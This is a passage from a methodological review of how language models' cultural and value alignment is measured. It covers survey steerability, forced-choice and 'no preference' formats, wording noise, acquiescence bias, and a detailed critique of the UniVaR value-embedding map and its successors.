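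The human survey data showed the same pattern, so this is a weakness of short questionnaires more than of language models. The models' results are also hard to interpret because each model answered for different countries, so a difference between Gemini and Mistral could be mistaken for a difference between two groups of countries. Still, finding that a model is close to Germany on individualism does not show that it is close to Germany in general.

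To test steerability, the researchers prompted the models to answer the same 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries would. They adapted one prompt from *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* and optimised another with software that searches for a better prompt, training it on half of the questions and their human answers. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers with the first prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimised one.

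The figure of 6.14 is so large that something other than culture is probably involved. If countries differ by about as much as in the first experiment, the models' answers would be at least 0.7 away from people's on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random answers would be about 0.4 away. The models may have applied the scale or the required format incorrectly.

A ratio of 1.94 is more believable. It means that another country's survey would usually be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model prompted to speak for that country. Even this may be too harsh on the model, because the human figures are probably national averages. Individual differences cancel out in averages, so national averages lie close together. A typical German respondent, like the model, would be further from the German average than the French average is.

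Later work suggests that prompts do steer models, but unevenly. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* reports that models can look strong on prominent values but remain weak on trust in institutions and democratic process. Yao and colleagues found that cultural role-play brought commercial models' answers to the Hofstede questionnaire closer to people's, but did not consistently improve their answers to open-ended questions. A prompt that improves a model's questionnaire answers may therefore do little to improve the advice it gives users.

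### When "no preference" is an option

A questionnaire can also create a preference by leaving out a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Their method made the model choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or in another, without the option of calling them equal.

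Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries. They paired every country with every other, in both orders and three times each, at a temperature of 1.0 to match the original study. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

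This result shows that a ranking of nationalities can depend on not letting the model choose a tie. It isn't an exact replication, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings while Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility curves to choices. Nor does it show that GPT-4o would treat people equally. OpenAI would presumably want the model to answer "no preference", and the model may have learned to do so while still favouring some nationalities in a task with no neutral option, such as ranking visa applications.

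In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could favour themselves, favour others or pick a balanced option. Every model picked the balanced option every time. The researchers removed that option because a test on which all models get the same score can't tell them apart.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how each format affects the results. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and compared the resulting ranking with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of the comparisons. When these neutral answers were excluded, the stated values matched the forced choices in the dilemmas more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

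When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to rank their values. The best design may therefore be to let a model decline when it states its values and force a choice when the situation would really require one. In either case, readers need to know how often the model would have declined.

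The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* still uses forced choice. It ranks countries, companies and prominent people based on thousands of choices by models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The rankings would be much easier to interpret if the dashboard also reported the share of pairs for which each model selects "no preference" when that option is available.

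### Forced answers and free answers

Letting the model answer in its own words also avoids forcing a choice. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared four formats: the survey's own options, the same options in reverse order, a statement on which the model had to take a clear stance, and a statement it could respond to freely. They tested GPT-4o (August 2024), GPT-4 (January 2024 preview), Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on the ten WVS questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and on Hofstede's 24 questions. The models answered as a married, educated 52-year-old man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. GPT-4o then converted the free answers into survey options, matching a manual check 95.7% of the time.

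The paper concludes that models align better with people when the models can answer freely. Its scores for English prompts on the WVS questions support this only weakly. These scores give partial credit for answers close to the human one, and the averages below are taken from them across 15 combinations of model and country.

| Format | Average score | Combinations in which it scored highest |
|---|---|---|
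| Original options | 66.8% | 2 |
| Reversed options | 66.3% | 3 |
| Own words, clear stance | 68.9% | 4 |
| Own words, free | 70.3% | 6 |

The free formats did best in 10 of the 15 combinations, but as two of the four formats, they would do best in seven or eight by chance. Their average advantage was about three points. Reversing the options raised or lowered the score by about eight points on average, and changed it by 24 points when GPT-4 answered as an American. Each score is based on only ten questions, so a few changed answers can change it a lot.

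The results for Bengali prompts look like a copying error, because for all five models, three of the four published WVS scores repeat the scores for English prompts, shifted by one column. The closed and free versions of Hofstede's questions also differ in content, not only in how freely the model can answer. The closed version asks how important pleasant colleagues are, while the free version asks for an opinion on the claim that they are "of utmost importance" to Germans.

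Between 4.75% and 7% of the free answers for Germany and the United States fitted no survey option, often because the model called religion or abortion a private matter. All the answers for Bangladesh fitted an option, as did those for the Philippines, which the researchers added as a check. A multiple-choice test would have hidden this difference. The researchers interpret the refusals as accurately reflecting individualist societies, but the models could equally be showing their usual caution for Western countries and reproducing stereotypes for the others.

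*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of answer formats and finds that their results conflict. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers look close to random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

### A stable answer can be meaningless

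Shen and colleagues explain why steady results are not enough reason to choose a format. A method that gave every option the same probability regardless of the question would be perfectly robust, because no rewording could change its results, but it would carry no information about the model. A useful method must also be expressive, meaning that its results change in response to relevant information, such as a country in the prompt, and bear some relation to what the model does.

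The researchers tested both properties on 206 WVS questions, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral v0.3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 families. They used a plain instruction, a version that began the model's reply for it, and a version with a trivial example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the labels on the options and replaced the letters with other symbols, such as digits.

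All three ways of reading answers (option-token probabilities, perplexity and sampled text) gave noticeably different results after these changes. Perplexity was the steadiest overall, perhaps because its distributions were flatter, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones with every method. Models that changed their answers more often when the prompt changed also tended to do so when the options changed, with a correlation of 0.90 for option-token probabilities and 0.93 for sampled text. Averaging over the three prompts did not remove the effect of relabelling the options.

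On expressiveness, adding a country to the prompt brought nearly all the results closer to that country's survey answers. For most models, the improvement was largest when measured by option-token probabilities. Sampled text barely changed for some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, so a researcher who looked only at probabilities would overestimate how far these models' replies adapt.

Survey answers correlated only weakly with ratings of actions under every method, with most correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Sampled text was not the steadiest method, but it gave somewhat higher correlations for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, at around 0.4.

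### Comparing noise with the differences between models

If every score contains some noise, researchers need to know whether it is small enough to ignore. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, propose a ratio for this. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

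Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt runs ten times. σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 prompts, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A value above 1.0 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

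Three of the 120 combinations had no usable ratio because a model refused to answer. The median ratio for the remaining 117 was 0.87, and 49 of them (42%) were above the threshold.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
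| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

GPT-4o was much noisier than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so more capable models do not always answer surveys more reliably. The noise figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is probably too low, because the researchers could not vary its random seed and recorded the noise from that source as zero.

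Nguyen and Ahmad add σ_seed and σ_prompt together as a conservative upper bound on the noise. This makes their threshold stricter than the usual formula for independent sources of noise, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. If σ_seed is 0.6, σ_prompt is 0.7 and σ_culture is 1.0, the sum gives a ratio of 1.3 and the answer fails, while the usual formula gives 0.92 and the answer passes. Fewer than 42% of the combinations would therefore fail under the usual formula.

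A bigger problem is the name σ_culture. It measures how much these 12 models differ from one another, and those differences may have nothing to do with culture. If every model gave the same strongly Western answer, σ_culture would be close to zero and even slight instability in the answers would push the ratio above 1.0, although the Western lean would be real. The ratio is best used for the narrower purpose of judging whether a study can tell two models apart.

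The broad Western lean persisted when the wording changed. All ten models that the researchers could place on the map were in its self-expression half, as GPT models had been in an earlier study by Tao and colleagues (2024). Their exact positions were much less stable. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, about the distance between some countries, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

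Answers can also be unstable when the ratio is low. The question on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because four models always gave the highest score. Yet 25 of 29 alternative prompts changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer. Most of these changes must have been small, since its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can create other problems. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, sometimes refused the original question. That version had a median ratio of 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's own wording, which asks how important God is. AceGPT-7B also refused the question about national pride, and Llama 3.1-8B refused those about homosexuality and abortion. The researchers excluded refusals because counting them as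 perfectly consistent answers would make these models look more reliable than they are.

### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

A model may lean toward one end of the scale whatever the question, and repeating and rewording the question will not expose this. Survey researchers look for it with reverse-worded items. For example, a questionnaire might include the statement that adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and later that they have no such duty. Someone with a clear view should agree with one and disagree with the other, so agreeing with both suggests a habit of agreeing.

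Didenko and colleagues report that response bias of this kind accounts for 81–90% of variance in language models and 9–16% in people. The figures come from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For a scale with midpoint m, they split each respondent's answers into two parts:

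trait = m + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

bias = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − m

A person who answers 5 to the first statement about parents and 2 to its reverse has a trait score of 4.5 and a bias of 0.5. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had included only the first statement, the model would have appeared to believe in family duty.

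If real traits explain most of the differences between respondents, those who score high on forward items should score low on reversed ones. Among people, the correlation between the two averages was indeed negative, from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five personality traits. Among models it was positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Under the study's assumptions, the share of variance due to bias is:

share = (1 + correlation) / 2

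This gives the published percentages. Excluding the five of the 56 models that gave the same answer to every item only lowers the models' range to about 78–87%.

The original claim is narrower than the version in *GYROval*. The percentages describe differences between models, not the variance in any one model's answers. If developers have trained all their models to be about equally agreeable, the real differences between them will be small, and even a modest bias will account for most of the measured differences. The study covers personality and attitudes to risk, so whether the same percentages hold for values is untested.

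Even so, the finding is worrying for studies that rely on internal consistency. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks and found that the models' consistency depended almost entirely on how many items were reversed (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). Consistency was about zero on balanced scales, but on scales with hardly any reversed items it was high enough that researchers would normally take it as proof of a coherent trait.

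Reversed items do not catch every bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models shifted their answers toward the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and more capable models shifted more. A model that always gives the socially desirable answer would agree that it stays calm and disagree that it worries, which looks just like a real trait. On values, such a model might endorse both tolerance and respect for tradition because both sound good.

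### Rankings that hold while scores move

*GYROval* has 224 scenarios that each offer two reasonable actions instead of a statement to agree with, so it could not use the test with reversed items. Didenko and colleagues instead checked whether the ranking of models stays the same when conditions change. They tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast, and counted how often each picked the more secular or more emancipative action.

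The scores depended heavily on the role the model was given. Models picked the action that the score counts 79.7% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour and 57.3% when they acted as an agent for a user. They also picked it more often in scenarios about family (75.6%) than about science (54.9%). The models' rankings agreed across roles, topics, two languages and two temperatures more than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. But some models in the middle of the table moved a long way, and T-Lite went from 19th to 4th on one axis.

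This suggests that a statement such as "model A is more secular than model B" can be safer than either model's score. But a consistent bias may also produce a stable ranking. The main test always showed the options in the same order, and the counted action came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify. A model that tends to pick the second option would look secular and emancipative in every role and on every topic. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the surviving records do not show how large the pilot was or which models it used. The researchers plan to repeat the test with the order reversed.

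### People's answers shift too

Defenders of survey tests can point out that people are also sensitive to wording and order, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Didenko and colleagues cite research in which people favoured early options when they read a questionnaire and late ones when they heard it. Yet few researchers would reject the WVS for this reason.

When people in two countries answer the same questionnaire, an order effect that is similar in both will largely cancel out when researchers compare the countries. Researchers can't count on this when they compare people with a model, because the same order may shift people's answers one way and the model's another.

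Effects that differ between countries do not cancel out, which is why survey researchers worry about measurement invariance. A simple model of a survey answer is:

answer = τ + λ × value + error

The value is what the researchers want to measure, λ is how strongly it affects the answer, and τ is the answer a person with a value of zero would give. To compare national averages, both λ and τ should be the same in each country. Suppose people in two countries feel equally strongly about family duty, but one country has hardly any care homes. People there may agree more readily that children must care for their elderly parents because they see no alternative. Their τ would then be higher, and a researcher would mistake a difference in services for a difference in values.

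Researchers disagree about how strict to be about this. Welzel, of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and his colleagues argue that the problem is overstated. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring it distorts conclusions. Didenko and colleagues cite Sokolov's analysis of Welzel's index of emancipative values, which found that only the part on personal choices such as abortion and divorce was comparable across countries. It would be odd to require models to pass a test that the human reference data fail, but flaws in those data don't make a model's score more trustworthy, since the score then contains the errors of both.

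The most practical response is to average over many differently worded prompts. If the wordings shift the answer in different directions, the noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of wordings, so a standard deviation of 1.2 across wordings becomes about 0.4 when ten are averaged. Repeating one prompt helps much less. In a study by Žatuchin that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one to 20 repetitions raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

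Averaging over prompts reduces only the errors that differ between them. If a model favours the first option and every prompt lists "agree" first, the average will be biased towards agreement however many wordings are used. Researchers therefore need to reverse the order of the options and include reversed statements, as well as varying the wording. The average may also differ from the answer a user gets, since the user sees the response to only one wording.

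### Evidence from 2026 models

The studies above differ a lot in how current their models are. Khan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before. The cover-letter experiment and the "no preference" result for GPT-4o also come from models of that period, and both would be easy to repeat on current models.

The best recent evidence concerns response bias, which has decreased but remains a problem. Meyer and colleagues tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026, including three versions of GPT-5.4, three Claude models and Grok 4.2. These models averaged 0.23 on an index of bias, compared with 0.09 for the average person and 0.48 for the open-weight models in their sample. The proprietary models were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

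Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only 2026 model in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, exceeded the threshold for sensitivity to wording on just one question. That is encouraging, but its ratio is a lower bound, and its answers about homosexuality still changed with the prompt.

Some researchers now ask models for a probability for each answer option instead of a single answer. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus on ten WVS indicators, and describes the method as relatively insensitive to wording. This method suits studies of what models have learned about a population better than studies of the advice they give.

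## UniVaR, a learned map of the values in model answers

A survey can reveal only the differences its questions cover. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to describe a model's values without first choosing a short list of dimensions. They argue that the six to 19 dimensions of established frameworks cannot capture everything people call a value, which includes human rights, Confucian ethics, Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, social etiquette and the empathy people expect from a health assistant.

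Two models could get the same score for tradition even if one stresses religious observance and the other stresses caring for parents at home. UniVaR (Universal Value Representation) is meant to address this problem. It is a small neural network that turns a question and a model's answer into a value embedding, a list of numbers whose meanings nobody has to define in advance.

The drawback is that nobody can tell from a UniVaR embedding which values it represents. A Schwartz score can show that one model puts more weight on security than another, but the distance between two UniVaR embeddings shows only that the answers differ in some way the network learned to detect.

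### From 87 values to a million answers

The researchers began with 87 values from five sources. Their main text names the WVS, Hofstede's cultural dimensions, two versions of Schwartz's theory and the Rokeach Value Survey, an older questionnaire in which people rank values. An appendix replaces one of the Schwartz versions with AllSides Media Bias, which rates the political leaning of news outlets. They then built the training data in five steps:

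1. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios for each value, and the open model Mixtral 8x7B turned them into questions. One asks whether the reader would rather work overtime to finish a project or delegate tasks to protect their work-life balance. After the researchers removed irrelevant questions by hand, 4,296 remained.
2. Mixtral paraphrased each question four times, which made 21,480 questions including the originals.
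3. NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, translated the questions. The whole study covers 25 languages.
4. Eight chat models answered the questions in the languages they support.
5. NLLB-200 translated all the non-English questions and answers back into English.

The eight models cover 42 combinations of model and language, according to the published list. At 21,480 questions each, they would give about 900,000 answers, close to the million that the researchers report. The researchers used seven more models, including ChatGPT, Llama 3 8B and Command-R, only for testing. All 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the map describes systems that few people still use. Other researchers could repeat the exercise, though, because Cahyawijaya and colleagues have released their code for generating questions, training the network and evaluating it.

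The researchers treat each combination of model and language as having its own values, so they count ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese separately. They cite earlier evidence that models express different values in different languages. That evidence is mixed, as Durmus and colleagues' results for Russian prompts showed.

Step 5 removes the most obvious clue to an answer's language, but it can leave others. NLLB-200's translations into English score 68.1 from French but only 33.9 from Quechua on chrF++, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100 and reflects overlap with a reference translation. A network might therefore recognise Quechua answers by their poor English. Answers originally written in English are not translated, which could make them recognisable too.

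### Pulling answers together and pushing them apart

The researchers use contrastive learning, which trains a network by showing it which examples belong together and which don't. They would prefer to isolate the parts of a model that determine its values, but they don't know which parts those are and can't inspect closed models.

Each training example consists of two sets of question-and-answer pairs from the same model in the same language. One set might include the overtime question and the other a question about vaccination. The same network turns each set into an embedding. Training adjusts the network to make these two embeddings more like each other and less like the embeddings of other sets.

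The InfoNCE loss measures how far the network is from this goal:

loss = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the two matching sets. The sum runs over the similarities between the first set and every candidate, including the match. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Training lowers the average loss over many examples.

Suppose the match has a similarity of 0.8, two other candidates have 0.2 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5. The three exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22, which add up to 7.67. The match's share is 4.95 / 7.67, or 0.646, and the loss is −log(0.646), or about 0.44. A network that gave all three candidates the same similarity would have a loss of 1.10. At a temperature of 0.1, the original similarities would give a loss of only about 0.003, and the network would learn almost nothing from this example.

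The actual training used batches of 64 examples, so each match was compared with 63 other candidates. There are only 42 combinations of model and language, so some must appear more than once in a batch, and the published formula would push apart examples from the same combination as well. This probably makes the training noisier without changing its goal. The researchers tried different limits on the number of question-and-answer pairs in a set and got the best results with a limit of five.

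The two sets contain different questions, so their topics are of little help in matching them. The network has to rely on features that a model's answers share across topics such as overtime and vaccination, and values are plausibly among them. If a model's answers in Chinese often stress obligations to other people, encoding that pattern will lower the network's loss.

The network can also lower its loss by detecting that a model often uses numbered lists or begins with "I recommend". Nobody labels the answers with the values they express, so the only training signal is which model and language they came from. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge in their derivation that the network may keep information that the two sets share but that is unrelated to values. They rely on translation and paraphrasing to remove this information, but some remains. In a published answer about homelessness,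 for instance, the SeaLLM model's English text still has the asterisks that mark bold headings.

### Guessing who wrote an answer

The researchers tested UniVaR on "value identification", which meant giving it single answers and checking whether the embeddings showed which of 127 model–language combinations each answer came from. Mixtral generated the test questions from four sources: the WVS, a Schwartz questionnaire, the GLOBE survey of societal and organisational culture, and ValuePrism, a dataset of situations that involve values, rights and duties.

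Two methods identify an answer's author. The nearest-neighbour method finds the 50 labelled answers with the most similar embeddings and picks the most common author among them. The linear method trains a simple classifier, which can give more weight to the useful numbers in the embedding and ignore the rest.

| Embedding | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier | Linear classifier, author among top ten guesses |
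|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.78% | 0.78% | 7.8% |
| Nomic Embed, the network from which UniVaR's training started | 1.03% | 7.11% | 33.29% |
| BERT | 1.78% | 10.57% | 42.20% |
| LaBSE, the best ordinary sentence embedding | 4.03% | 11.76% | 47.48% |
| UniVaR | 20.37% | 18.67% | 61.70% |

An accuracy of 20% is about 26 times the chance rate, which is impressive for a test based on one answer at a time. Accuracy was similar across the four sources, ranging from 17.5% to 21.5%. UniVaR did as well on GLOBE and ValuePrism, whose values overlap least with the training data, as on the WVS.

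UniVaR's advantage over other embeddings is less impressive than it looks, because UniVaR is the only one the researchers trained to separate authors. Ordinary sentence embeddings mostly reflect topic, so the nearest neighbours of an answer about vaccination are likely to be other models' answers about vaccination. UniVaR's advantage over LaBSE shrinks from a factor of five to 1.6 with a linear classifier, which can learn to ignore the topic. Ordinary embeddings therefore contain much information about who wrote an answer.

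A simpler way to remove the topic is to take an ordinary embedding of each answer and subtract the average embedding of all the models' answers to the same prompt. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), this raised a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing eight models from 66.0% to 83.8%. The same subtraction would make a useful baseline for UniVaR. If it closed most of the gap between ordinary embeddings and UniVaR, UniVaR's advantage would come mainly from ignoring the topic, and its score would be weak evidence that it captures values.

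### Style and traces of translation

Models are easy to recognise from their answers even when nobody asks them about values. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers to a wide range of prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on another model's paraphrases of the answers still reached 91.4%, and one trained on Chinese translations reached 91.8%. With the words in random order, accuracy was 88.9%.

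Modarres and colleagues found the same kind of persistence in newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. They paraphrased each answer in full, then removed its formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and some words at the beginning and end. Their classifier still identified which of eight models had written the answer 55.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

These studies have far fewer candidates than UniVaR's 127, so the accuracies aren't comparable. But they show that plenty of other clues survive translation and paraphrasing, the two steps meant to leave UniVaR with little except values. Some of what survives may be values, since a paraphrase keeps an answer's opinions. But it also keeps the choice of facts, the amount of detail and the order of the argument.

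Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran a control to test this objection. They took questions that involve no values, such as a request to implement a search algorithm in Python, and tried to identify which model wrote each answer. UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6%, while the ordinary embeddings scored between 2.6% and 6.6%. If UniVaR had learned habits that appear in everything a model writes, it should have done much better, so the control counts against the simplest version of the objection.

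The test on code doesn't rule out the possibility that UniVaR recognises habits that appear only when a model gives advice. UniVaR was trained only on answers to questions about values, and a Python program differs from those answers in vocabulary, format, length and purpose. A network that recognised a model by how it hedges its recommendations would also fail on code. A better control would use questions that have the same form but hardly involve values, such as whether to fry an egg in butter or oil. Researchers could also train a second network in the same way on practical questions and test it on the value questions. If it did nearly as well as UniVaR, identifying which model wrote an answer would not require information about its values.

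In a separate test for traces of translation, the researchers used the embeddings to identify the original language of European Parliament speeches from single sentences translated into English. UniVaR was right 8.4% of the time, compared with between 12.3% and 17.6% for the other embeddings. When the researchers put the sentences into a question-and-answer format, closer to UniVaR's training data, its accuracy doubled to 17.1%. This was a larger proportional rise than for any other embedding, although most of the others still scored higher. UniVaR seems less sensitive to translation than most embeddings, but the rise suggests that tests in unfamiliar formats understate what it can detect. The Python control may have the same weakness.

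### A likeness to human cultures, judged by eye

The researchers drew the map with UMAP, which reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Each dot is one question and answer. Answers in the same language mostly cluster together, whichever model wrote them, even though training pushed different models' answers apart, including those in the same language.

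Chinese, Japanese and Korean lie near one another on the map, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute to shared Confucian and Buddhist values. German, French and Spanish also lie close together, which they attribute to European values, as do Arabic, Indonesian and Malay, which they attribute to Islamic values. English lies some distance from the other European languages, much as English-speaking countries have their own region on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Aya and JAIS, two models trained on large amounts of translated text, vary less between languages, which fits the idea that translated training data carry one set of values into many languages.

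Translation could produce some of this pattern even without differences in values. Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017), in *Found in Translation*, studied professional English translations of speeches in the European Parliament. Using only the grammatical patterns in 1,000-token passages, their classifier picked the correct original language out of 14 in 75.6% of cases, compared with 7.1% by guessing. Its mistakes were mostly between related languages. The researchers also built a rough family tree of European languages from the English translations alone.

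French and Spanish answers could therefore be neighbours on UniVaR's map because their English translations are similar. English may be separate simply because English answers are the only ones that were not translated. Rabinovich and colleagues could tell translated from original English with more than 95% accuracy.

This explanation doesn't easily account for Arabic and Indonesian, which are unrelated languages but lie close together. The evidence from the European Parliament also comes from long passages translated by people, while UniVaR uses machine translation and shorter answers. Values may well account for part of the map. A simple test would be to translate the English answers into French and back before computing their embeddings. If the embeddings moved towards the French cluster, translation would explain at least some of the distance between the English and French clusters.

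The researchers also compare their map with the human map only by eye, printing the two side by side and pointing out similar groupings. Anyone who looks for similarities between two maps with many regions will usually find some. UMAP makes the similarities harder to judge because it can distort the distances between clusters.

Researchers could check UniVaR's map numerically by correlating the distances between languages with the distances between the corresponding populations in the WVS, then seeing whether the correlation remains after they account for how closely the languages are related. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes a numerical check for a different kind of embedding, computed from the wording of the questions in a Schwartz questionnaire. It compares how similar the values are to one another in the embeddings and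 in people's answers, and finds substantial agreement. Randomly generated embeddings show no meaningful values.

### What individual answers show

Cahyawijaya and colleagues also publish pairs of answers that UniVaR places close together or far apart. In one distant pair, someone asks whether to get an experimental vaccine. ChatGPT recommends in Chinese that anyone eligible get vaccinated as soon as possible, while in English it replies that it can't give personalised medical advice and suggests seeing a professional. The researchers describe the difference as one between social responsibility and freedom of choice, but the English answer looks more like a standard medical disclaimer.

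Another pair fits their account better. When someone asks whether to seek help with a goal, SeaLLM's English answer recommends trying alone first, to build confidence, while ChatGPT's Indonesian answer calls asking for help a wise step. Most readers would probably recognise this as a difference between individualism and collectivism. But ten chosen examples can't show how often large distances reflect differences in values. To find out, people would have to label a random sample of pairs without knowing how far apart UniVaR had placed them.

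The researchers also tried to move a model across the map by training Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to prefer answers that other models had given in Chinese to answers they had given in English. After 3,000 training steps, its distance from the Chinese reference answers fell from 9.72 to 5.00, and its distance from the English ones rose from 3.50 to 8.29.

Phi-2's opinions and style both changed, so its move across the map could reflect either. Its early answer rated being able to rely completely on friends and family as "not very important", but after 2,000 steps its answer rated this as very important. One late answer about laughing at a friend's joke contains the sentence "This can promote the promotion of friendship", which reads like a clumsy translation. Sun and colleagues found that a model easily picks up another model's style when trained on its answers. They trained one copy of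 a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

A developer could still use UniVaR to check whether an update has changed how a model answers questions about values in Korean, then read the answers that moved most on the map. In their ethics statement, the researchers describe UniVaR as a tool for comparing models, languages and cultures, not as a benchmark of how adequately any model is aligned.

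### A higher score on the same task

Later researchers have nevertheless used the identification task as a benchmark. In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system around the Qwen3-32B model, designed to separate the cultural content of a text from the task it describes. They tested it on hate speech, social bias, cultural knowledge and UniVaR's task, which they classify as "value reasoning".

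CALM beat UniVaR on every measure, with 23.9% against 20.4% for nearest neighbours and 23.0% against 18.7% for the linear classifier. Shen, Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that CALM separates values from other features of a text. But they designed CALM to pick up what they call latent cultural signals, such as tone, formality and indirectness. These could easily help it recognise an author without providing any information about values. CALM also has about 240 times as many parameters as UniVaR, which may account for some of the improvement.

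They repeated the translation test too, and CALM identified the original language slightly less often than UniVaR (16.0% against 16.7% in the question-and-answer format). This result makes it less likely that CALM's gain comes from traces of translation, but the test doesn't check for differences in style between models.

Calling the task "value reasoning" is misleading because the correct answer is a label such as "ChatGPT in Korean". A system can predict this label without capturing what the model's answer recommends or whether any Korean would accept it. If every model gave Korean users the same suitable advice, the advice would not reveal which model wrote it, and scores on this benchmark would fall even though multicultural value alignment had improved.

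*VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes an embedding that avoids this problem. Like UniVaR, it has many dimensions, but it learns from labels for named values, rights and duties. Seven language models vote on the label for each text, and people decide unresolved cases. Its distances should therefore be easier to interpret, although they depend on language models recognising values correctly.

### Maps built on people's answers

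Another way to give a map meaning is to base its axes on human survey data. *VALCON* (2026) does this with the ten WVS questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. It converts the answers of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, into coordinates using weights calculated from national survey results. A move to the right then means a move towards self-expression values, as it would for a country. This is much easier to interpret than a move on UniVaR's map, but the method again relies on a short list of dimensions, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it has the sensitivity to wording that Nguyen and Ahmad found with the same ten questions.

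Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models on a map together with about 95,000 WVS respondents. They used 242 WVS questions and converted the answers of both people and models into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values. For each value, a model's score is:

score = Σ_q w_q × Σ_a P(a|q) × φ(a)

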